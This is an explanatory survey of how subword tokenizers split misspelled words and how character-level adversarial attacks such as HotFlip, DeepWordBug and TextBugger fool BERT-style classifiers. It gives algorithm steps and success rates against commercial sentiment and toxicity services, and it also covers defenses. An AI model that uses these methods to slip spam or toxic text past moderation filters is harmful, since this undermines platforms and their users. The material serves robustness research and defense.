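# Typos, look-alike characters and subword tokenizers: how character-level edits break pretrained language models

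## How a subword tokenizer reads a misspelled word

A pretrained language model is a neural network that developers first train on a large body of general text and then adapt to a particular task, such as telling favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones. BERT, which Google released in 2018, is the best-known early example. RoBERTa is Facebook's retrained version of BERT, and GPT-2 is a text generator that OpenAI released in 2019. For all three, a separate program called the tokenizer splits the text into pieces from a fixed list, the vocabulary, and passes the model a number for each piece instead of its letters. The model uses each number to look up a learned vector, the piece's embedding, and starts its computation from these vectors.

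A subword tokenizer splits a string into tokens, each of which can be a whole common word, a fragment such as "ing", or a single character or byte. The resulting sequence of tokens is the string's segmentation, and a small change of spelling can alter it completely. *Character-level White-Box Adversarial Attacks against Transformers via Attachable Subwords Substitution* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of "boston", which is one token for BERT, and "bosfon", which is split into "bo", "sf" and "on". None of these fragments is related to the city. Segmentation damage occurs when a character edit replaces a word's usual tokens with unrelated ones.

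Since 2017, researchers have built attacks that search for damaging typos. As defenses, they have tried running a spelling corrector before the model, using models that read characters or bytes, and using larger or differently trained models. How bad the problem looks depends heavily on where the typos come from, because accidental typos fall on words by chance, while a spammer can try many misspellings and keep the one that gets through.

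### Why models stopped reading whole words

Older neural systems had one vocabulary entry per word. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, put the usual size at 30,000 to 50,000 words, far too few for a language like German, whose speakers freely form compounds such as "Abwasserbehandlungsanlage" (sewage treatment plant). These systems replaced every word outside the list with the same placeholder, the unknown token, so the word's content was lost. Hugging Face's guide *Tokenization algorithms* describes the drawbacks of two alternatives. A much longer word list needs an enormous table of embeddings and still leaves out new words. Splitting text into single characters covers every word, but it makes sequences much longer, and an "l" carries far less meaning than "love".

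A subword tokenizer gives frequent words their own vocabulary entries and splits rare words into known parts. Sennrich and colleagues reasoned that a competent translator can often work out an unfamiliar word from its parts, and they examined 100 rare words in their German training data to see how often this might apply. They counted 56 compounds, 21 names, 6 loanwords and 5 words with transparent prefixes or suffixes. Typing errors are not among their categories, and the parts of a misspelled word may not have meanings, as the parts of a compound do.

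Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) found in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* that subword models were less robust than word-level models to typos chosen by an adversary. They describe the intuition that subwords should help, because the correct letters in a misspelled word give the model something to work with, while a word-level model has only the unknown token. But because a word-level model turns most typos in a given word into that same token, an adversary can do little more than delete the word. With a subword model, each typo produces a different input, and the adversary can try them all. This finding doesn't settle how subword models handle accidental typos.

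### Longest match first: WordPiece

BERT's tokenizer uses a method called WordPiece, which *Fast WordPiece Tokenization* (Song, Salcianu and colleagues, 2020) describes in two steps. The tokenizer first splits the text into words at spaces and punctuation. Then it works through each word from the left, repeatedly cutting off the longest prefix that is in the vocabulary, until nothing remains. Pieces that continue a word start with "##", so "on" at the start of a word and "##on" inside one are separate entries with separate embeddings.

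The published segmentation of "bosfon" implies that the tokenizer finds no entry for "bosfon", "bosfo", "bosf" or "bos", so it takes "bo". The longest piece it can take from the remaining "sfon" is "##sf", which leaves "##on" to complete the word.

Changing one letter can change how the tokenizer splits the letters before it. Song and colleagues illustrate their algorithm with a tiny artificial vocabulary that contains "abcdx", "a", "##b", "##c", "##cdy" and "##dz". The string "abcdx" is a single token, but changing its last letter to z produces four tokens, "a", "##b", "##c" and "##dz", although the first four letters are intact. Other edits barely change the tokens. Sun, Hashimoto and colleagues (2020), in *Adv-BERT*, note that BERT already splits "robustness" into "robust" and "##ness", so the typo "robustnesss" only adds a final "##s". But the typo "inspird", for "inspire", becomes "ins",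 "##pi" and "##rd".

If no vocabulary entry matches the rest of a word, WordPiece discards the pieces it has already found and returns the unknown token, written [UNK] in BERT, for the whole word. In the toy vocabulary, "abcz" becomes [UNK] because "a", "##b" and "##c" match but no entry covers the z. BERT's vocabulary has entries for the ordinary Latin letters, so an English typo made of plain letters normally yields fragments. [UNK] appears mainly when a word contains a character that the vocabulary lacks.

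A tokenizer can also return [UNK] for a correctly spelled word. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi et al., 2025), a study that trained fourteen models differing only in their tokenizers, includes the Turkish word "ineğin" ("the cow's") among its examples. Multilingual BERT's tokenizer returns [UNK] for this word but splits the misspelling "inekin" into "in" and "##ekin".

### Merges over bytes, and the unigram method

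GPT-2 and RoBERTa use byte-pair encoding, a compression technique that Sennrich and colleagues adapted to split words. Training starts by splitting every word into characters and adding an end-of-word mark. The algorithm then counts all adjacent pairs of symbols, joins the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and repeats this a set number of times. To segment a new word, the tokenizer splits it into characters and applies the learned merges in order.

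Sennrich and colleagues show four merges learned from the words "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider": r joins the end-of-word mark, l joins o, "lo" joins w, and e joins the final r. These merges split "lower", which is not among those words, into "low" and "er". If the w and o are swapped to give "lwoer", the l and o are no longer adjacent, so "lo" can't form, and neither can "low", which is built from it. The result is "l", "w", "o" and "er".

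GPT-2's version starts from bytes instead of characters. Computers store text as bytes, each of which has one of 256 values, and every Unicode character is a short sequence of bytes. *Tokenization as Finite-State Transduction* (2024) explains that a vocabulary containing all the basic symbols can represent any sequence of them. A tokenizer with all 256 bytes in its vocabulary therefore never needs an unknown token. At worst, it splits a word into single bytes. GPT-2's tokenizer splits "ineğin" into "ine", "ğ" and "in". This preserves every character, but the model may not have learned anything useful about the fragments.

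ALBERT, a version of BERT with fewer parameters, and T5, a Google model that treats every task as turning one text into another, use the unigram method instead. According to Hugging Face's *Unigram tokenization*, training starts with a large vocabulary and drops the entries whose removal matters least, but always keeps single characters. Each remaining token has a probability based on its frequency. A segmentation's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and the tokenizer picks the most probable segmentation.

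In Hugging Face's toy corpus, the token counts add up to 210, with 16 for "un" and 15 for "hug". The tokenizer splits "unhug" into "un" and "hug", with probability 16/210 × 15/210, or about 0.0054. Swapping the last two letters gives "unhgu", whose second half matches only single-letter tokens, so the best segmentation is "un", "h", "g", "u". The counts are 15 for "h", 20 for "g" and 36 for "u", so the probability is about 0.00009, roughly sixty times lower.

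The three procedures can treat the same misspelling differently. Altıntaş and colleagues include the old spelling "capitall" among their test items. Multilingual BERT's WordPiece tokenizer splits it into "capital", "##l", and the unigram tokenizer of XGLM, a multilingual model, splits it into "capital", "l". Most of the other tokenizers, which are mainly byte-pair, produce "capit", "all", probably because "all" is so common that its merges come early and join the "a" to both "l"s before "capital" can form. The segmentation alone doesn't show how much meaning survives such a split, so that has to be measured separately.

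### Counting edits

A character edit inserts, deletes or substitutes one character, or swaps two adjacent ones. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) applies three of these edits to "development", which is a single token when spelled correctly. The table also includes the substitution that Liu and colleagues made in "boston".

| Edit | Misspelling | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Swap | develpoment | de, vel, p, oment |
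| Deletion | develoment | de, vel, oment |
| Insertion | develfopment | dev, elf, op, ment |
| Substitution | bosfon | bo, ##sf, ##on |

The usual measure of how much a misspelling differs from the intended word is the edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into the other. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines it letter by letter. If the two strings begin with the same letter, that letter is dropped from both and adds nothing to the distance. Otherwise, the distance goes up by 1, and the edit chosen is whichever of the three leaves the smallest distance between the remaining strings. "Haloo" is at distance 2 from "Hello" because e becomes a and the second l becomes o, while "Helo" is at distance 1. Swapping two neighbouring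 letters counts as 2 edits under this definition, but many papers count it as one, so a "one-edit" attack in one paper may allow more than a one-edit attack in another.

Even a single edit gives an attacker many options. Abad Rocamora and colleagues show that a sentence of n characters, over an alphabet of m symbols, has at most (m + 1)(2n + 1) strings within one edit of it. For a 100-character sentence over 26 letters and a space, that is up to 5,628 strings. The number grows exponentially with the number of edits.

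### Typos by chance and typos by choice

Random noise consists of edits that a program draws by chance, or copies from real typing errors, without looking at the model. An adversarial edit is one that a search has picked because it makes the model fail. The two can start from the same set of permitted misspellings and still give very different results, because random noise measures an average over the set and an adversary looks for its worst member. Pruthi and colleagues write this worst case as

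R = E[ min 1(C(s′) = y) ]

Here s′ runs over the permitted misspellings of a sentence, C(s′) is the model's answer, y is the right answer, and 1(…) equals 1 when the answers match and 0 otherwise. E averages over sentences. Suppose a sentence has 200 permitted misspellings and the model gets one of them wrong. A misspelling picked at random will cause an error once in 200 draws on average, while an adversary who tries all 200 will always find the one that fails.

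R is the accuracy under attack, the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly after the adversary's best edit within a set budget. In practice, the search for that edit is often incomplete. For two edits, Pruthi and colleagues keep the most damaging single edit and then look for a second. This may miss a worse pair, so the accuracy they measure is an upper bound on the worst-case accuracy.

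The attack success rate is the share of originally correct answers that the attack turns into errors. If a is the clean accuracy and r is the accuracy under attack, the rate is (a − r)/a. When r is instead the accuracy under random noise, the same fraction gives the relative drop, which Altıntaş and colleagues report.

Sun and colleagues measured both. Their BERT model correctly labelled 92.9% of sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. One typo in a randomly chosen word lowered this to 86.1%, a relative drop of about 7%. One typo in the word to which the model was most sensitive lowered it to 69.0% in one of the paper's tables and 70.3% in another. By either figure, the attack succeeded on about a quarter of the sentences that the model had classified correctly. The 7% drop may overstate the effect of purely random typos. With ten typos in random words, accuracy fell to 39.3%,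 well below the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests that the program chose words at random but still searched for a harmful typo in each.

Sun and colleagues found the sensitive word using gradients, which show how strongly the model's error responds to a change in each part of the input. This is a white-box attack, meaning that it uses the model's parameters and gradients. A black-box attack uses only the model's outputs and has to proceed by trial and error, which usually takes hundreds of queries, according to Liu and colleagues. Subwords also complicate white-box attacks, because a model like BERT has gradients for tokens rather than letters, and these don't directly show which letter to change.

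### Why the first and last letters are usually off limits

Pruthi and colleagues allow edits only to the inner letters of a word, because an attack that makes a sentence unreadable for people tells us little about the model. They also leave unchanged any word of fewer than four letters and all stopwords (very frequent words such as "the"). The idea of editing only inner letters comes from psycholinguistic work by Rawlinson (1976) and Matt Davis (2003), which showed that people can understand text with jumbled inner letters as long as the first and last letters of each word stay in place.

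That research is about changing the order of letters, so it supports swaps more directly than deletions, insertions or neighbouring keys. The rules also describe real typing poorly. A finger that slips on the first key can turn "own" into "9wn", an example from Sun and colleagues, who found that such slips were the most damaging kind of typo for BERT. Attackers have no reason to follow the rules either. Abad Rocamora and colleagues call the rules unrealistic, partly because they forbid adding or removing spaces, which attackers do in practice.

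Sun and colleagues also tested how often people notice typos. Ten readers looked at 100 sentences for three seconds each. With one typo per sentence, they spotted an error in 15.9 sentences on average when the typo was in the word BERT's answer depended on most, and in 19.8 when it was in the word BERT's answer depended on least. With up to five typos per sentence, the averages were 18.8 and 41.3. The researchers guess that errors in very familiar words like "it" are easy to notice, while BERT's answer hardly depends on those words.

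## HotFlip, DeepWordBug and TextBugger, 2017 to 2018

Much of the later research on adversarial typos starts from three attacks published in 2017 and 2018: HotFlip, DeepWordBug and TextBugger. Their original targets were networks that read text one character or one whole word at a time, rather than BERT. Most were convolutional networks (CNNs) or long short-term memory networks (LSTMs). A CNN slides small filters along the text to detect short patterns, such as particular runs of letters. An LSTM reads the text in order and carries forward a summary of what it has read.

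### HotFlip

HotFlip is a white-box attack that uses gradients to choose which character to change. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) designed it for networks that take in each character as a one-hot vector, a list of numbers with one place for every symbol in the alphabet. The list holds a 1 in the current character's place and a 0 everywhere else. Replacing the letter a with b, which the researchers call a flip, subtracts 1 at a's place and adds 1 at b's.

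The attack tries to raise the loss, written J, which measures how wrong the network's answer is. The gradient gives a slope for every place in every one-hot vector: how quickly J would rise if the number there went up slightly. The estimated effect of a flip is the slope for the new letter minus the slope for the old one:

∂J/∂x(b) − ∂J/∂x(a)

HotFlip considers replacing the letter at each position with every other letter. For each such flip, it computes a directional derivative, the slope of the loss in the direction of that flip, and picks the flip with the highest value.

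Suppose the text is the single word "bad" and the alphabet has only four letters. The slopes in this table are invented.

| Position | Current letter | Slope for a | Slope for b | Slope for d | Slope for x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 2 | a | −0.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | d | 0.2 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.4 |

Changing the final d to b scores 0.6 − (−0.1) = 0.7. Changing the middle a to x scores 0.5 − (−0.3) = 0.8, the highest of the nine possible flips, so HotFlip would produce "bxd". The largest slope in the table is for b in third position, but that flip ranks second because removing the d gains less than removing the a.

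An insertion or deletion shifts every later letter by one place, so HotFlip treats it as a series of flips. Deleting the first letter of "bad" changes b to a, a to d, and d to a blank. The first two flips score 0.1 and 0.3. If the slope for a blank in third position is 0.1, the last flip scores 0.2, for a total of 0.6. To compare series of different lengths, HotFlip divides each total by √(2N), where N is the number of flips. The deletion then scores 0.6/√6, or about 0.24, which is still lower than the single flip's score of 0.8/√2, or about 0.57.

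All these scores come from one forward pass, which computes the network's answer, and one backward pass, which computes the gradients. An attacker without gradients would have to run the network once for each candidate.

HotFlip uses a beam search to make several edits. At each step, it computes new gradients for the b most promising altered texts, extends each by one more edit, and keeps the best b results. A search for r edits takes on the order of b × r passes in each direction. Testing every candidate exactly would take on the order of b × r × L × |V| passes for a text of L characters and an alphabet of |V| symbols. With a beam of 10, five edits, 200 characters and 70 symbols, HotFlip needs about 50 passes in each direction, while exact testing needs about 700,000 passes.

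Estimating a flip's effect from the slope saves computation but is less accurate, because a slope describes only very small changes and a flip is a large one. Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou (2018) compared the estimates with the true rise in loss on German sentences in a follow-up on translation, *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation*. The rank correlation was 0.61, which is high enough to find harmful flips but not to find the worst one reliably.

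Gil, Chai and colleagues (2019), in *White-to-Black*, measured how much beam search helps HotFlip against a character-level network that detects toxic comments. HotFlip needed an average of 13.8 flips to change the network's answer when it kept one candidate at a time, 4.6 with a beam of 5 and 4.5 with a beam of 10. Random flipping took 56. Nearly all the benefit of the wider beam came from the roughly 15% of comments that mostly repeated the same swear words. On the others, HotFlip needed about 2.2 flips whatever the beam width. A slower version, which used gradients only to shortlist flips and then ran the network on each of them, lowered the overall average to 3.2.

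#### The test on news stories

Ebrahimi and colleagues tested HotFlip on a network that sorted stories from the AG's News dataset into World, Sports, Business and Science/Technology. The network passed the characters through 1,000 convolutional filters, each six characters wide, and then through a two-layer LSTM. The attack used a beam size of 10 and could change up to 10% of a story's characters. It could not turn a word into another word in the vocabulary, because that would be more likely to change the meaning.

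The attack made the network give a wrong answer with at least 90% confidence on more than 90% of the stories. With the threshold at 50% confidence, the attack changed 4.18% of the characters on average, or roughly one character in every four words. Some stories needed far fewer changes. Changing "mood" to "mooP" in a report about Soweto's 100th birthday moved the network's answer from World, with 57% confidence, to Science/Technology, with 95%. About 80% of the chosen edits were flips, and deletions outnumbered insertions by two to one.

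To check that people could still follow the stories, the researchers took 600 that the network had classified correctly and added typos to half of them that made the network misclassify them. At least three crowd workers labelled each story. Their median accuracy was 87.49% on the clean stories and 85.71% on the altered ones, a drop of less than two percentage points.

#### Training on the attack's own examples

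An obvious defense is adversarial training, which adds altered texts with their correct labels to the training data. Ebrahimi and colleagues compared three versions of it, limiting the attack to flips and dropping the confidence requirement.

| What the training added | Errors on clean text | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.27% | 98.16% |
| Random character changes | 8.60% | 95.63% |
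| Noise in the character embeddings | 8.03% | 87.43% |
| HotFlip's flips | 7.65% | 69.32% |

Training on random typos hardly helped, one of the earliest signs that random noise does not prepare a network for adversarial edits. Training on HotFlip's own flips worked best and improved accuracy on clean text, but the attack still succeeded more than two-thirds of the time. The researchers attributed this to a difference between the training and test attacks. To save time, the training attack computed gradients once and applied all its flips together, while the test attack used the full beam search.

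The follow-up on translation also shows that the value of gradients depends on the attacker's aim. When Ebrahimi and colleagues edited every word they could in German sentences, swaps chosen by gradient lowered the BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human translation, to 4.94. Random swaps did slightly more damage, lowering it to 4.74, because almost any choice ruins the output with that many typos. Gradients gave a clear advantage when the attacker wanted a specific error. For example, one misspelling of "Psychotherapeut" made the system call a psychotherapist a "psychopath" while leaving most of the sentence unchanged.

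### DeepWordBug

An outsider can't compute gradients for a model that runs on a company's servers, but DeepWordBug, a black-box attack, needs only the confidence scores the model returns. Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018) describe it in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*. The program first ranks the words by their importance to the model's answer and then misspells the highest-ranked ones.

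DeepWordBug has four ways to score a word. In the formulas below, F is the model's prediction score for the text in brackets, xᵢ is the word under test, and n is the number of words in the text. The examples use the word "favorite" in "This is definitely my favorite restaurant".

| Score | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Replace-1 | F(x₁, …, xᵢ, …, xₙ) − F(x₁, …, unknown, …, xₙ) | The full sentence, minus the same sentence with an unknown word in place of "favorite" |
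| Temporal Head | F(x₁, …, xᵢ) − F(x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) | "This is definitely my favorite", minus "This is definitely my" |
| Temporal Tail | F(xᵢ, …, xₙ) − F(xᵢ₊₁, …, xₙ) | "favorite restaurant", minus "restaurant" |
| Combined | Temporal Head + λ × Temporal Tail | A weighted sum of the two scores above, where the attacker sets λ |

Temporal Head suits networks that process text from left to right, but it leaves out everything after the word. Temporal Tail uses the text after the word, and the combined score uses both sides. The number of queries is proportional to the length of the text.

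The program then works down the ranking and makes one random edit in each word. "Team" can become "Taem" by a swap, "Texm" by a substitution, "Tem" by a deletion or "Tezam" by an insertion. A swap counts as two edits toward the budget, and the others count as one each. The published algorithm continues until it has used the whole budget, even if the model's answer has already changed.

The choice of edit makes little difference when the target model processes whole words. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a dictionary of at most 50,000 words covers only a tiny part of all possible letter strings, so a random edit almost always produces a string outside it. The network then receives the unknown token, whatever the typo was. In their tests, the scoring method mattered more than the type of edit.

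The researchers attacked two networks, an LSTM that read words and a nine-layer CNN that read characters, on eight datasets of news, reviews, questions and email. With up to 30 edits per text, accuracy fell by an average of 68% for the LSTM and 48% for the CNN. These relative drops come from the scoring method that worked best on each network, Temporal Tail for the LSTM and Replace-1 for the CNN. On AG's News, the LSTM's accuracy fell from 90.5% to 21.3% and the CNN's from 90.0% to 30.8%. Temporal Tail was much weaker against the CNN, with an average drop of 32%.

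The average AG's News story in these tests had 41 words, so the limit of 30 edits let the program misspell about three-quarters of them. Misspelling random words under the same limit lowered the LSTM's accuracy only to 89.3%. This drop is oddly small, because 30 words chosen at random from 41 should include most of the important ones.

The attack's misspellings were better at getting legitimate email blocked than at getting spam through. In the Enron email dataset, about 70% of the unknown tokens occurred in spam, so the network had learned to treat an unknown word as a sign of spam.

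Altered texts often worked against networks other than the one they were made for. Texts that fooled one word-level LSTM lowered the accuracy of other networks from around 90% to between 20% and 50%. Defenses recovered part of the loss. Training a network on 20,000 altered texts raised its accuracy on such texts from about 12% to 62%. An off-the-shelf autocorrector restored accuracy to between 62% and 82% when each attacked word had one edit, but to only 34% when each had lost two letters, compared with 25% for guessing among the four categories.

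### TextBugger

TextBugger has a white-box and a black-box version, and Li, Ji and colleagues (2018), in *TEXTBUGGER*, built it with commercial services in mind. The white-box version ranks words by gradient. A word's importance is the slope of the model's confidence in its current answer with respect to that word:

C(xᵢ) = ∂F_y(x)/∂xᵢ

Here F_y is the confidence in class y. The black-box version first ranks sentences, on the assumption that a few usually express the reviewer's opinion and the rest describe facts. It sends each sentence to the model separately, discards those that get a different label from the full document, and sorts the others by confidence. It then deletes one word at a time from each remaining sentence and records how far the confidence drops.

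For each important word, the program generates five candidate changes, which the researchers call bugs:

- a space inside the word, as in "f oolish"
- the deletion of an inner letter, as in "folish"
- a swap of two inner letters, as in "fooilsh"
- a look-alike character or a neighbouring key, as in "fo0lish", with a zero
- a different word with a similar meaning, such as "silly"

The last of these edits replaces a whole word with one of its five nearest neighbours in a set of word embeddings, so TextBugger's results don't measure the effect of typos alone.

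DeepWordBug picks its edit at random, whereas TextBugger tries all five candidates on the model and keeps the one that lowers the model's confidence most. TextBugger stops as soon as the model's answer changes. It also abandons a text if the altered version becomes too different from the original. A separate neural network turns the sentences into vectors, and the cosine similarity between the original and altered versions must stay above 0.8.

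In white-box tests on IMDB film reviews, TextBugger fooled a linear classifier on 95.2% of the reviews, a CNN on 90.5% and an LSTM on 86.7%, while changing between 4% and 7% of the words. Changing a random 10% of the words fooled these models on less than 3% of the reviews.

#### Results on commercial services

Li and colleagues ran the black-box version against ten sentiment services and models, and also against five toxicity detectors. This table compares its results on IMDB reviews for the four largest providers with those of DeepWordBug, which changed a fixed 10% of words.

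| Service | Accuracy before the attack | DeepWordBug's success rate | TextBugger's success rate | Words TextBugger changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud NLP | 85.3% | 43.6% | 70.1% | 1.9% |
| IBM Watson | 89.6% | 34.5% | 97.1% | 8.6% |
| Microsoft Azure | 89.6% | 56.3% | 100% | 5.7% |
| Amazon AWS | 75.3% | 68.1% | 100% | 1.2% |

The attack on Amazon's service changed only two or three words in an average IMDB review of about 216 words, and it took under five seconds per review. Attacks on toxicity detectors succeeded less often. TextBugger succeeded on 60.1% of comments against Perspective, Google's toxicity detector, and DeepWordBug succeeded on 33.5%.

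The most common edit against Microsoft's and Amazon's services was an inserted space, while against IBM's it was a character substituted with a look-alike or a neighbouring key. The researchers suspect that these substitutions work well because strings like "fo0lish" are rarer in ordinary text than plain typing errors and so less likely to have their own embedding.

The TextBugger paper also tested two defenses, spelling correction and adversarial training. When Microsoft's spelling checker corrected the text first, the attack's success rate on the IMDB reviews fell from 100% to 32.2% against Azure and to 20.8% against Amazon. The checker corrected fewer than 10% of the word replacements, which contain no spelling mistakes. Adversarial training lowered the success rate against the LSTM on the same reviews from 86.7% to 11.6%, but the defender needs many examples of the attack.

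#### The user study

In the user study, 297 crowd workers labelled 500 original and 500 altered texts as positive or negative, or as toxic or non-toxic. They correctly labelled 95.5% of the originals and 94.9% of the altered texts, although every altered text had fooled a model. Li and colleagues also asked them to mark anything that looked wrong. The workers found 30.1% of the planted changes and 38.0% of the mistakes already in the texts. Inserted spaces were the easiest to spot. Workers often noticed a zero in place of an o, but seldom a 1 in place of an l.

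### Objections to the attacks

Later researchers questioned whether these attacks produce texts that anyone would write or accept. Vijayaraghavan (2019) warned in *Generating Black-Box Adversarial Examples for Text Classifiers Using a Deep Reinforced Model* that DeepWordBug can destroy a text's meaning if it adds too many misspellings. One of Gao and colleagues' own examples supports this. In an email about gas pipelines, "gas system to the carthage" becomes "gsa ststem tp hte caethage".

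*ReinforceBug* (Sabir, Babar and Gaire, 2021) called TextBugger's success rate "an overestimation" after testing it against networks that detect spam, toxic comments and negative reviews. The paper's text says TextBugger changed more than 59% of words on average, but its tables show 21% to 47%, depending on the dataset. Even 21% is far above the 1% to 10% that Li and colleagues usually reported. TextBugger also altered almost 98% of the web addresses in a set of Twitter messages, and a spam message with a broken link is useless to the spammer even if it gets past the filter.

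The comparison is not entirely fair to TextBugger. Li and colleagues required altered texts to score at least 0.8 for similarity to the originals, but those in Sabir and colleagues' tests averaged about 0.6 on the same kind of measure. The version Sabir and colleagues ran apparently didn't enforce the original limit, so it could keep changing words. They were also promoting a rival attack, which succeeded less often than TextBugger but changed far fewer words and didn't alter web addresses.

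Le, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Perturbations in the Wild*, checked whether people use such misspellings. They generated every variant that each attack could make of five common offensive words and looked for variants that at least 50 Reddit commenters had used. Of TextBugger's variants, 51.6% met this threshold, and none of DeepWordBug's 31 did. For a list of more than 3,000 offensive words, only 7.1% of TextBugger's variants and 0.27% of DeepWordBug's appeared anywhere in 34 million comments on news sites. People who want to disguise a word more often repeat letters ("diiirty"), add hyphens or change capitals, and they tend to keep the word's sound. This matters less to an attacker who needs only one message to get through than to anyone using these attacks to estimate how a filter will cope with ordinary users.

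Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) also found evidence in TextBugger's favour. For *Adversarial GLUE*, they used 14 methods, including TextBugger, to build a set of difficult test questions, and they concluded that TextBugger was the most effective and valid of the attacks they compared. They discarded between 87% and 93% of its examples, but other attacks lost similar shares or more. Many of TextBugger's discarded examples had failed to fool a second and third model, a test that does not measure whether people could read them. Others changed more than 15% of the words, or human judges disagreed about the answer.

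Some of the damage to meaning comes from TextBugger's word replacements. In sample outputs printed by Abad Rocamora and colleagues, DeepWordBug turns "campaign" into "cmpaign", which a reader can easily correct. TextBugger replaces "campaign" with "countryside", so that security forces were on alert "after a countryside marred by violence", and a reader can't tell from the sentence what the original word was.

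### What researchers believed by the end of 2018

The DeepWordBug and TextBugger papers both attribute their attacks' success to the unknown token. That explanation implies that a model that can represent any string should hold up better, but Pruthi and colleagues found the opposite for adversarial edits in 2019.

There were already reasons to doubt that removing the closed vocabulary would protect models from typos. HotFlip's target built a vector for each word from its characters, and the attack still defeated it almost every time. Ebrahimi and colleagues found that the nearest neighbours of "loral", a misspelling of "local", included "moral" and "coral", and those of "taln", for "talk", included "tall" and "tale". Neither original word was among the closest matches. A word-level network would have treated the misspellings as unknown words, but the character-level network gave them vectors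 close to those of different words. DeepWordBug also reduced the accuracy of the character-level CNN, although by less than that of the word-level LSTM.

Subword models had fared badly too, even with purely random noise. *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation* (Belinkov and Bisk, 2017) tested three German-to-English translation systems. Nematus used byte-pair encoding, char2char read only characters, and charCNN built word vectors from characters. The table gives their BLEU scores. The swaps affect every word of at least four letters, and the keyboard typos replace one letter in each word with a neighbouring key. The last column uses real mistakes from Wikipedia edits and language learners' essays, which covered about 40% of the words.

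| System | Clean text | Swaps | Keyboard typos | Real mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nematus (subwords) | 34.22 | 3.39 | 0.61 | 10.68 |
| char2char (characters) | 29.97 | 5.68 | 2.96 | 12.68 |
| charCNN (words from characters) | 34.79 | 9.25 | 6.40 | 14.02 |

The systems had different designs and training data, so the table can't show that subwords caused the larger losses. The noise was also much heavier than ordinary typing errors. Still, the subword system came last in every noisy column. Given a German text with scrambled letters, it copied most of the misspelled words into its English output. All three systems were trained on correctly spelled text, and none had broad pretraining like that later used for BERT.

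## Typo attacks on BERT and RoBERTa, 2019 to 2024

In 2019, Pruthi and colleagues tested BERT and other classifiers on film reviews with typos chosen by an adversary. BERT was the most accurate on clean reviews, but after a single typo it was less accurate than an older kind of network that took whole words as input. BERT had seemed better prepared for misspelled text than the networks in the early attacks, because it was pretrained on a great deal of text and rarely needed the unknown token.

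### Trying every typo in a review

The test compared four classifiers that label reviews as positive or negative. Three were bidirectional LSTMs, which read each sentence in both directions. One looked up a vector for each whole word, one built each word's vector from its letters, and one combined the two. The fourth was BERT.

The adversary could swap two neighbouring inner letters, drop an inner letter, add one, or replace one with a neighbour on the keyboard. For one-edit attacks, the program ran the classifier on every permitted misspelling until one changed the answer, so the one-edit figures are the worst case under these rules. DeepWordBug and HotFlip instead rank words or estimate the effects of edits first. The table gives accuracy in percent.

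| Input | Clean | Swap | Drop | Nearby key | Add | Any one edit | Any two edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole words | 79.2 | 64.3 | 63.7 | 60.2 | 60.0 | 58.6 | 40.2 |
| Words and characters | 80.5 | 63.9 | 62.8 | 58.4 | 57.8 | 56.6 | 35.6 |
| Subwords (BERT) | 90.3 | 64.1 | 59.2 | 54.3 | 46.2 | 45.8 | 24.6 |
| Characters | 70.3 | 53.6 | 48.8 | 40.8 | 33.8 | 32.6 | 14.0 |

One edit turned about half of BERT's correct answers into errors, compared with about a quarter of the word-level network's. With two edits, BERT's accuracy was far below the 50% expected from guessing. BERT's accuracy at judging whether two sentences mean the same thing also fell, from 89% on 200 sentence pairs to 60% with one edit and 31% with two.

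The typos rarely changed the sentiment people read in a review. In a check of 50 altered reviews that had fooled a classifier, 48 still expressed the original sentiment, compared with 49 of 50 unaltered ones.

Training BERT on misspelled reviews did little to protect it from typo attacks. When Pruthi and colleagues added randomly misspelled reviews to its training data, its accuracy under one edit fell slightly, to 41.0%. Adding misspellings that had fooled the model raised accuracy only to 47.0%, because what it learned didn't carry over to attacks on new words. Placing a word recogniser in front of BERT worked much better.

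### Do more options explain the result?

Pruthi and colleagues attribute BERT's larger losses to subwords, which give the adversary more inputs to choose from. If they are right, the gap between BERT's losses and the word-level network's should be larger for types of edit that can be made in more ways. The word "beautiful", for example, allows six swaps of neighbouring inner letters and seven deletions, but about 200 insertions.

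The table fits this prediction. When the adversary can only swap letters, BERT and the word-level network both score about 64%. When it can only add letters, the word-level network loses another 4 points, BERT loses another 18 and the character-level network loses another 20.

But the number of options can't be the whole explanation. The network that combines words and characters also receives a different input for every misspelling, like the purely character-level one, yet insertions lower its score by only 6 points more than swaps do. It probably relied mainly on its word vectors, so changes in the character input affected its answer less. BERT also differs from the LSTMs in size, design and pretraining, so its extra losses may not all come from subwords. The word-level and character-level LSTMs have fewer such differences between them.

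Another way to test the explanation is to limit how many different inputs an attacker can produce with typos. *Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) grouped words that could turn into the same typo and gave all the words in a group, along with their misspellings, a single code. BERT then read the codes instead of the text. The attacker could make one edit in every word, far more than one or two per sentence. Even against the worst combination of edits, BERT's accuracy averaged 71.3% over six tasks. Without the codes, a BERT model trained on additional misspelled examples scored 12.2% against a simple greedy attack.

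### The word matters more than the typo

Sun and colleagues studied how the damage from a typo depends on which word contains it. Their program chose a word, either by gradient or at random, and ran BERT on several misspellings of it. If BERT's answer changed, the program stopped. Otherwise, it kept the most harmful typo and chose again. The table shows BERT's accuracy on film reviews, which was 92.9% without typos.

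| Typos per sentence | In the most important words | In random words | In the least important words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.0% | 86.1% | 91.7% |
| 3 | 57.5% | 74.8% | 89.0% |
| 5 | 53.6% | 60.8% | 87.2% |
| 10 | 53.0% | 39.3% | 83.9% |

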